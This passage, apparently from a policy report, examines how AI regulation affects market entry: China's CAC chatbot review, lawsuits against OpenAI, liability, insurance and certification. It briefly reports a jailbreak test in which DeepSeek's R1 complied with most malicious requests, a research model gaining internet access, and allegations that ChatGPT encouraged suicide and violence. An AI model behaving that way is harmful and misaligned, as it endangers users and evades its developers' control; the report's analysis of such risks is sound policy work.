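Moving out of the EU would not help much, because the Act applies to any company that sells AI there. A start-up that moves from Berlin to Texas still has to comply unless it gives up the European market, which a young European company usually depends on more than an American one does.

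There seems to be no causal study yet of how the AI Act has affected the entry of new firms. The French data regulator CNIL (2025) points out that researchers can measure a law's effects only once it has had its full effect and they have something to compare it with. The Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

Data on European AI activity can easily mislead. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) examines a hiring index whose median across 27 countries was negative from 2021 to 2023, then rose to 6.8 in 2024 and 8.0 in 2025. The AI Act became law in 2024, but the timing doesn't show that it caused the rise, part of which only restored the level before 2021. Investment totals can mislead too, since IT infrastructure appears to have taken 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but only 28% when just the figures for EU member states are used.

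The histories of individual developers suggest that money has mattered more than the Act so far. Aleph Alpha stopped trying to compete with the largest general-purpose models in 2024, before the Act imposed any duties on them, because it could not make a business out of such expensive models. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after those duties began to apply. Most of that money came from ASML, which had asked the EU two months earlier to pause the Act.

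## China under security review and filing before public release

China comes closer than any other large country to licensing AI developers. Officials must test a chatbot before a company can offer it to the Chinese public, and they can keep it offline until they are satisfied. The system has been running since August 2023, long enough to see which developers have lasted under it.

### How a company gets approval

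In April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules that would have required developers to ensure that all their training data and output were true and accurate. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, call this standard effectively impossible. Chinese scholars published objections, and large companies, particularly Baidu, lobbied quietly. The final rules require only that developers take "effective measures" to improve accuracy.

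The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Companies and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to the public are exempt. A service offered to the public must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm if it could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, this includes any ordinary chatbot.

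The measures say little about the procedure. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced it together in 2024 from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers:

1. The company registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality.
2. For a public product, it makes a second filing through the provincial office of the CAC. This includes its own safety assessment, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
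3. It gives officials test accounts so that they, or possibly contractors, can question the model.
4. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again.
5. Once the CAC accepts the filing, the company can launch the service.

No company formally fails, but some may repeat the fourth step for a long time. The lawyers disagreed on details such as whether provincial offices run their own tests or only forward documents to the central CAC.

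Scholars also disagree about whether this is licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many companies merely register their assessments with local offices. Sheehan argued that the CAC had turned registration into something like a license by withholding acceptance until it was satisfied. A company that can't launch without that acceptance is in much the same position as one that needs a license.

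Beijing's officials began giving companies one-on-one guidance, and the average filing time there fell from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing accounts for about 30% of the country's approved models, so the shorter wait matters nationally, but companies in provinces with less experienced officials may wait longer.

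### What officials test

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, details the assessment. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must contain none of these risks, so a model that gave bad answers to 200 of 2,000 questions would still pass.

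Eight of the 31 risks fall under "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and most of the rest are commercial wrongs, such as copyright infringement, or harms to people's health, reputation or privacy. None specifically covers a model escaping its developer's control or helping someone build a biological weapon, though a catch-all for illegal content might include the latter.

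A developer can't pass by making its model refuse every political question. It needs at least 500 test questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history, and at least 500 that it should refuse. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported in 2024 that the CAC wanted far more than these minimums. Companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

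The review therefore favors companies that can predict what officials will accept. Large and well-connected companies should have an advantage, and Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. But a start-up can also hire one of the specialized agencies that now help companies pass, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Ben's Bites' *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test*. The agencies' fees are a fixed compliance cost, which Beijing's free guidance presumably reduces.

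The political test may also be easier to pass than it sounds. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) tested models on questions based on the Chinese rules. Five of 11 international models met the threshold, including models from the Claude and GPT series, though none of the five had been built for Chinese censors. Official reviewers may be stricter than the benchmark.

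If developers can retrain a model until it passes, the main effect should be that they adapt their models, as DeepSeek did. Early in 2025, its R1 model answered a question about China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea in detail. By that summer, an updated version said less and defended the official position more firmly, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025).

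### More than a thousand approved services

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted filings for 1,245 generative AI services by October 31, 2026, according to its *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). A company whose app simply calls an approved model needs only a lighter registration with a local office, and 955 apps had been registered this way.

| Date | Services filed | Apps registered |
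|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | not available |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The earlier figures come from Cui (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *988 Generative AI Services Had Completed Filing by June 30* (2026). In September and October 2026, the CAC accepted more than two services a day.

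The table gives running totals of services, not companies. One developer can file several services, and a service that closes may stay in the total, so the table is a much better measure of entry into the market than of survival. It also doesn't show how many companies gave up, because the CAC doesn't publish unsuccessful filings. Bit Wise cites a May 2024 estimate that China had 305 models, of which about 45% had completed the filing. Sixty of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to release them. Excluding those would raise the share to at most 56%.

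Many products seem to reach the public without approval or break the rules after getting it. Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026) reports that officials dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first stage of a 2026 enforcement campaign. That is over six times the number of filed services and registered apps combined, although officials may have counted many small tools that did not need to be filed.

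### The first eight and the survivors

On August 31, 2023, eight developers opened their models to the general public with official approval. Pandaily's *China Approves the First Batch of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* lists them. They were two large internet platforms (Baidu and ByteDance), an established AI company (SenseTime), three start-ups (Zhipu, MiniMax and Baichuan) and two state-backed research institutes. Yicai Global's *Baidu, SenseTime, ByteDance Among First Eight to Open Public Access to LLMs* reported that Alibaba was still waiting for approval. The CAC evidently did not favor only large companies, since Baichuan was less than a year old.

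TechNode's *11 Chinese tech companies granted permission to fully release ChatGPT-like tools* (2023) suggested that early approval could be an advantage because the chatbots were so similar. Three years later, any such advantage is hard to see. Zhang, in *Do China's "Six AI Dragons" Earn Only 10% of What OpenAI and Anthropic Do?*, reports Epoch AI's estimates of yearly AI revenue in September 2026:

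| Developer | Type | In the first eight? | Yearly AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Platform | Yes | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | Platform | No | $2.4 billion |
| Zhipu | Start-up | Yes | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | Start-up | No | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | Start-up | No | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | Start-up | Yes | $0.8 billion |

The four start-ups earn about 42% of this total. Their real share is smaller, because the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of model access and leave out other AI income. Independent developers have still kept a larger share of the Chinese market than one would expect if only companies close to the regulator could survive.

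Baichuan turned from general-purpose models to medicine, releasing a medical model in October 2025. A lack of approval can't explain the change, because Baichuan had been among the first companies to get it. Another well-known start-up, 01.AI, stopped training very large models around the beginning of 2025 and began building business software on other companies' models, including DeepSeek's. It had contact with regulators too, since it helped to draft the national standard.

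New developers are still arriving. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three big companies from other parts of the technology industry that now train their own models from scratch. It compares them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash.

### Giving models away

Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. The interim measures regulate services to the public, so they apply more clearly to a company that runs a chatbot than to one that only publishes weights. But most Chinese open-weight developers also run chatbots in China, which gives them a reason to train their models to pass the review. Foreign users who download the weights then get the political training too, unless someone removes it.

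Open weights help a model spread but make it hard to charge for. When Zhipu released GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026, 12 other companies were selling access to it on the marketplace OpenRouter within a day. After 20 days there were 26, and eight of them charged less than Zhipu. Total use of the model rose by 17%, but Zhipu's share of it fell from 88% to 22%. Zhang also reports an estimate that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

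A platform can tolerate this better because it also earns money from advertising and cloud computing. Moonshot has tried to keep some of the income by changing its license. A company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue now needs a separate agreement to sell access to the Kimi K3 model. However, the courts have yet to settle whether model weights can be copyrighted.

### Chips, subsidies and price cuts

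Price cuts probably did more than the security review to force Baichuan and 01.AI out of the competition. In May 2024, DeepSeek released a model at a very low price, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu cut their own prices within weeks. Start-ups then had to pay for ever larger training runs while earning less from each customer. DeepSeek had money from its parent, a hedge fund, and the platforms had profitable older businesses. Tencent and Alibaba together spent about 120 billion yuan (roughly $17 billion) on AI investment in a single quarter of 2026, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek, Zhipu and Kimi Compete for Room at the Frontier* (2026).

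Computing power has also been scarcer in China than in the United States, which began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Singer and Sheehan think the first restrictions had only a modest effect, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied. Later shortages may have delayed a DeepSeek model. A shortage should favor companies that bought chips early or trained their models efficiently, and DeepSeek did both.

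Government subsidies, by contrast, help small companies survive. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Notice on 2026 Subsidy Applications* (2026) offers vouchers for computing power, model access and training data. The computing vouchers cover only capacity rented from an unrelated company, so they are more useful to a start-up than to a platform with its own data centers. Private investment has been less steady. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the year to the first quarter of 2025, but Moonshot raised about $7.5 billion in 2026, and Zhipu and MiniMax have sold shares in Hong Kong.

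Official support can bring controls beyond the filing rules. After R1 became famous, provincial authorities reportedly screened DeepSeek's potential investors and told headhunters not to approach its staff, and some employees handed in their passports. Founders who saw this might prefer to attract less attention, but there is no sign so far that developers are holding back for that reason.

### Why approval did not leave only a few firms

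American drug approval drove many small companies out of research. China now has more than a thousand approved AI services, and founders set up 55,000 generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*. Most of those companies presumably build on models that others have trained.

The main difference is that approval burdens AI developers less than drug companies. A wait of two to four months can hurt a start-up that is short of cash, but many small companies only need the lighter registration for apps. A model developer can also sell to businesses or launch abroad during the review, as Bit Wise notes, whereas a drug company may need years of trials before it can sell anything. Developers can retrain a chatbot to fix wrong answers, but a drug company usually has to abandon a drug that doesn't work.

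The CAC does not limit how many approvals it grants, so an approval has little scarcity value and is unlikely to make developers cautious the way a valuable charter can make a bank cautious.

China protects its developers from foreign competition. Article 20 of the measures lets the CAC have foreign services blocked, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer theirs in mainland China. *A Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Security Assessment Requirements* (Xie and Zhao, 2023) reports that in July 2023 a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services without a Chinese permit. Some of China's many developers may survive because they don't have to compete with the strongest foreign products.

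China therefore shows that prior approval can coexist with many firms when the review is quick and developers know how to pass it. It is weak evidence about a license that requires proof that a model is not dangerous, because no test comparable to China's 2,000 questions exists for that. No one can tell how many more developers China would have without the review.

### Safety beyond the political test

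Passing the review does not seem to make a model hard to misuse. In September 2025, CAISI, the American government's testing center, evaluated the updated version of R1 that had become stricter about the South China Sea. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI has an interest in showing that American models are better, and it mostly tested downloaded copies, which lack any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service. But anyone can download those copies, so testing them is more relevant for open weights.

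DeepSeek also failed the AI Safety Index. But around the time R1 came out, 16 Chinese companies made safety commitments similar to those developers from around the world had made in Seoul in 2024. A few weeks later, Chinese organizations launched a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and Sheehan see these steps as signs of growing concern about extreme risks. The China Media Project is more skeptical, arguing that the pledges reflect a view of safety that puts the Party's political security first.

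Some of the work companies do to pass the review could still help with other dangers. The national standard requires them to check their models for hidden backdoors, monitor for attacks and retest after major updates. A team that can train a model to refuse questions about separatism could use similar methods to make it refuse questions about nerve agents, if officials or customers wanted that.

The exemption for internal use is a larger gap. A Chinese developer does not have to file a model it uses only to write code or do research, however capable the model is. The review would therefore not cover a research model like the one that gained internet access at OpenAI.

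## Lawsuits and insurance for AI developers

China's review does not cover models that a company uses only internally, but under liability rules a company can owe damages if such a model hurts someone. In the United States, at least twelve states had sued OpenAI by the end of November 2026.

### The suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI first, in June. On October 14, eight states filed separate but coordinated suits. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe even though it gave dangerous medical advice, fed users' delusions, and encouraged or failed to discourage suicide and violence (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Iowa added a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Texas sued on October 23, and California and Oregon followed in November.

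California's suit against OpenAI concerns dangers closer to those that frontier AI laws address. In it, Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the company a "public nuisance" (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). He accuses it of failing to keep its models secure and of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

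Families have also sued. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law has helped bring roughly sixteen cases in California, many of which are now in a single coordinated proceeding. In Florida, a woman is suing OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

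OpenAI replied to the states that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). A company that has to change its product has good reason to want its competitors to change theirs. In August, Meta settled similar claims over social media for $18 billion and then urged rivals to adopt the safety measures it had accepted (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

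Some penalties would grow with the number of users. Texas is seeking $10,000 per violation, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026). At that rate, a company with a million violations would owe $10 billion, and a start-up with a thousand would owe $10 million. Lawyers' fees are more like a fixed compliance cost, since even a small company needs a full defense.

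A developer's legal exposure may also depend partly on its political enemies, because officials choose whom to sue. Seven of the eight states that sued in October have Republican attorneys general. Klibanoff notes in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026) that Paxton, the Texas attorney general, was running for the US Senate with money from Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI. States led by Democrats have sued too, and these political ties don't make the claims wrong.

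### The FTC inquiry and the price of a promise

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It reportedly wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported later in October that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that Anthropic expected the inquiry to be costly and thought it might change how the company designs models.

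The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices. A deception case requires a misleading claim, and the state suits also rest largely on what OpenAI told parents and users. A developer that advertises its safety work gives officials more statements to check than one that says nothing. This could favor companies that say little about safety over companies that work carefully, although the FTC can act against unfair practices even when a company has not misled anyone.

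### New liability law in Washington and Brussels

The SAFE AI draft in Congress would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. One example might be an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer without being asked. Today, the victim would usually have to prove that the developer was careless, which is hard when nobody outside the company knows how it trained the model.

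European Union member states must apply a new product liability directive from December 9, 2026. It covers products that reach the market after that date, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. If the technology makes that proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link. The directive covers medically recognized psychological harm, which matters for chatbots, and does not cap damages. If the developer is outside the EU, the victim may be able to sue its importer or its European representative.

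However, only people can claim under the directive, so a business that loses money in a cyberattack cannot. The directive also does not cover discrimination, for example by a hiring system. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to help victims whose claims depend on proving someone's fault. It would have given them easier access to evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume a causal link in some cases. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault still fall under 27 national laws, and studying them costs a small company more, relative to its size, than a large one.

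### Which developers liability favors

| Developer | How much can victims collect? | Can it stop further harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Rich incumbent | Everything, short of a catastrophe | Yes, by changing or withdrawing the model |
| Start-up with few assets | Only what it owns | Yes, while it stays in business |
| Publisher of open-weight models | Perhaps little, because the harm is hard to trace | No, because copies stay in use |

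A rich incumbent can pay for everyday harms. Oregon is seeking at least $2 billion from OpenAI (OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026). That is about 0.14% of OpenAI's valuation, which Texas puts at over $1.4 trillion in its own suit (Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT*, 2026). A start-up worth $50 million could pay at most 2.5% of such a claim. By Shavell's reasoning, the start-up has less reason to take care and can charge less.

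Business customers, however, have reason to prefer rich developers. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have promised to cover certain customers' costs if copyright owners sue them over a model's output. The same promise from a start-up is worth much less, because the start-up might go bankrupt before it can pay. Liability should therefore favor rich developers where customers expect to share the blame, though it should still favor poor ones where the victims are people who have no dealings with the developer.

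Victims may also sue a start-up's richer partners. When families sued the chatbot company Character.AI over harm to their children, some of them also sued Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. Both companies agreed to settle in January 2026. If such suits become common, large companies may inspect start-ups more carefully or refuse to work with them, as DuPont did with implant makers.

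Open-weight publishers face the risks that are hardest to control. Their models can stay in use for years, like the old aircraft that kept Cessna in court, and users can remove the safeguards. But someone who misuses a downloaded model leaves no record with the publisher, so a victim may never find out which model was used. The EU directive also exempts free and open-source software unless it is supplied commercially. A company that builds such software into a product is liable for the software's defects, so it has a reason to test what it downloads. The exemption protects hobbyists and universities, but a small app maker could have to pay for a flaw in a model it did not train.

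### When the harm exceeds every developer's assets

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $20 trillion. That cost is extreme but not absurd, since the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. The expected harm is $20 billion a year, so society should be willing to pay up to that much each year to remove the danger.

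| Who bears the loss | Most it can lose | Expected yearly loss | Worth paying $2 billion to prevent? | Worth paying $5 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $20 trillion | $20 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Developer worth $4 trillion | $4 trillion | $4 billion | Yes | No |
| Developer worth $1.4 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $1.4 billion | No | No |
| Start-up worth $50 million | $50 million | $50,000 | No | No |

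Every developer in the table is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the full damages, including one worth $4 trillion, a value that Google's parent company passed in January 2026. Richer companies still have more reason to be careful, so the mix of firms matters, but even an industry made up only of giants would spend too little on safety. The table also overstates what giants could pay victims, because much of a developer's value comes from its expected profits, which would probably vanish after such a disaster.

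In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes letting courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been far worse. If a near miss had a 5% chance of happening each year, an award of $400 billion would give the developer an expected cost of $20 billion, equal to the expected cost to society. But if the near miss did $1 billion of damage, the award would be 400 times the harm, and the Supreme Court has said the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of even ten times the harm. The start-up could still lose no more than $50 million, whatever the award.

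### When insurers make companies safer

Texas dealt with judgment-proof drillers, who couldn't fully pay the damages they owed, by making them buy bonds or insurance. AI developers could face the same requirement, but insurance can also make a company less careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) sets out when the benefits of insurance should outweigh this effect.

The company in the earlier example has $50 million in assets and skips a $3 million precaution that would remove a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm. If the law makes it insure the full $1 billion, the premium is about $10 million without the precaution and close to nothing with it, so the company pays the $3 million. But this works only if the insurer can check whether the company took the precaution. Otherwise the premium is the same either way, and the company has no reason to take the precaution.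 Its incentive is then weaker than it was without insurance, because its own $50 million is no longer at risk. Economists call this moral hazard.

Insurers can fight moral hazard by inspecting companies, setting conditions, charging riskier companies more, and making customers bear part of each loss. They can also pay for safety research. But some insurers have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged superficial compliance, so Trout does not assume that insurance helps.

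Trout argues that insurance can help most where other pressures to prevent harm are weakest. Companies already have a reason to prevent small product accidents, because buyers avoid products that hurt their users. They have much less reason to prevent a rare catastrophe that hurts strangers. Trout thinks these pressures are weak in frontier AI because developers are racing for market share, rivals can copy one company's safety research, and founders tend to be overconfident. One developer's disaster could also ruin the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power, but no single company would bear all of that damage.

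Trout does not expect the market to provide this insurance by itself. He recommends a narrow mandate that requires a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, a single specialized mutual, owned by the developers it insures, would cover them all. The mandate would bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they cover, because a developer using one would only be insuring itself. Trout warns against a broad mandate with shallow coverage, which would focus on routine risks.

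A single insurer wouldn't have to cut prices to keep customers, and it would have records of every developer's accidents. But if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic owned it as a mutual, they would help decide what a new competitor had to pay or prove. The mutual would then be much like a licensing office run by incumbents, so a government would have to supervise how it treats entrants. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though he says it did not pay for the research.

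The nuclear industry offers a partial model. Each American reactor operator has to buy $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion, so each has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. But the law limits the industry's liability to roughly that total, and a $20 trillion disaster would cost more than a thousand times as much.

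### What insurers exclude and offer

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude AI liabilities. Verisk, which writes standard policy language for many insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers can pay for one large accident, but a flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

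Some specialist insurers are starto cover AI risks. Munich Re has covered the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the start-up Armilla began selling policies for chatbot errors through Lloyd's of London in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with a safety standard and audits for AI agents. These products mostly insure businesses that use AI against routine errors rather than catastrophes.

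The largest developers have struggled to buy enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims. Start-ups rarely have that option, so the exclusions may hurt small companies most, especially if their customers insist on insurance.

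### Testing combined with liability

If liability alone is too weak, a government could add testing. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer that decides how novel an AI system to build, whether to test it on a few users, and whether to release it to everyone. More novel systems are more valuable, but their harm to society is harder to predict.

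Let u be a system's total value, which the developer captures in its price, and h the harm to each person. If there are N households plus the developer, society gains from a release only when

u ≥ (N + 1)h

Without rules, the developer counts only its own share of the harm, so it releases the system whenever u ≥ h.

Requiring approval is not enough, because the developer still chooses what to build. Suppose it can build a system worth $100 million that does $80 million of harm, or one worth $90 million that does $10 million of harm. A regulator would approve either, since each does more good than harm. The developer prefers the first because it earns $10 million more, although the second is worth $60 million more to society after subtracting the harm.

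Unlimited liability would solve this in the model, but Guerreiro and colleagues also consider a developer that can't pay more than its revenue. Suppose a system earns $100 million and has a 10% chance of doing $2 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million, so nobody should release it untested. But the developer expects to pay only 10% of $100 million, or $10 million, so it releases it anyway.

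Now suppose the law also requires a test that reveals the harm. If the system is dangerous, liability would take all the revenue, so the developer gains nothing by releasing it. If it is safe, the developer earns its $100 million. Testing and limited liability together give the developer the right incentives at each stage.

| Policy | Builds the right system? | Tests when it should? | Releases only good systems? |
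|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing alone | No | Yes | No |
| Testing and approval | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limited liability alone | No | No | Yes |
| Mandatory testing and limited liability | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The combination falls slightly short of the best outcome because it also delays systems that are safe enough to release immediately. The result also depends on the strong assumptions that the test is cheap and reveals all the harm, that courts can measure the harm, and that harm rises with the number of users, so that a small test is nearly harmless. The last assumption would fail for a model that escaped during the test. An open-weight publisher that charges nothing has no revenue to lose, so liability capped at revenue would not deter it.

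A later version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), reaches a different conclusion. It assumes that developers are more optimistic than society and that regulators can't observe their beliefs. If society puts the chance of a $2 billion harm at 10% and the developer puts it at 1%, the developer expects even unlimited liability to cost it only $20 million. So it releases a system that earns $100 million, although society expects to lose $200 million. In this version, mandatory testing followed by regulatory approval reaches the best outcome, even if developers have limited liability.

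The two versions conflict less than they seem. The 2026 model starts with a system that already exists, so it leaves out the choice of what to build, which was the reason approval fell short in the earlier version. It also scores outcomes by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too fearful, the policy that scores best will block good products. When a release can't be undone, as with open weights, a small trial release has no value in the model, and the regulator has to either allow or forbid the system.

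Both versions have only one developer, so they can't show which developers would survive. But if several developers disagreed about the danger, liability would deter the worried ones more than the optimists. The companies still selling the product would then be those most likely to underestimate a risk.

### Protection from lawsuits for certified developers

Before joining OpenAI, Dean Ball proposed a different combination in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government would authorize and oversee private bodies that certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would get a safe harbor from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. The private bodies could update their standards faster than a legislature and might pay enough to hire experts.

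The safe harbor is worth most to companies with a lot to lose. If certification costs $5 million a year, a large company that expects $500 million a year in misuse claims would pay for it. A start-up with $50 million in assets and a 1% chance of a ruinous claim would save only $0.5 million in expected losses, so it would stay out. The companies that lawsuits deter least would therefore be the least likely to accept private oversight, though some might join anyway if customers or investors demanded a certificate.

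If a certificate is easy to get, careless companies may also want it more than careful ones do. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a leading certifier at the time, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one.

Certifiers that compete for customers would have the same reason to be lenient as the evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where drivers choose their own testing garage. Garages with more local competitors were more likely to pass a car, and drivers tended to leave garages that failed their cars. AI developers would be far fewer than drivers and far more valuable as customers, so losing one could put a certifier out of business.

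Ball answers that the government could revoke a negligent certifier's authorization, and every developer it had certified would lose the safe harbor. This would give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. The threat is less believable if one certifier covers most of the industry, because officials might hesitate to expose all the leading developers to lawsuits at once.

If the certifier is lax, victims of misuse can't bring the lawsuits that might have made up for it. The device makers that lost their legal protection in the 1990s seem to have become safer, which is a reason to be careful about granting it. A certifier also has much less to lose from a disaster than an insurer, which must pay the claims. A legislature could narrow that gap by making certifiers pay part of the damages when a developer they approved causes harm.
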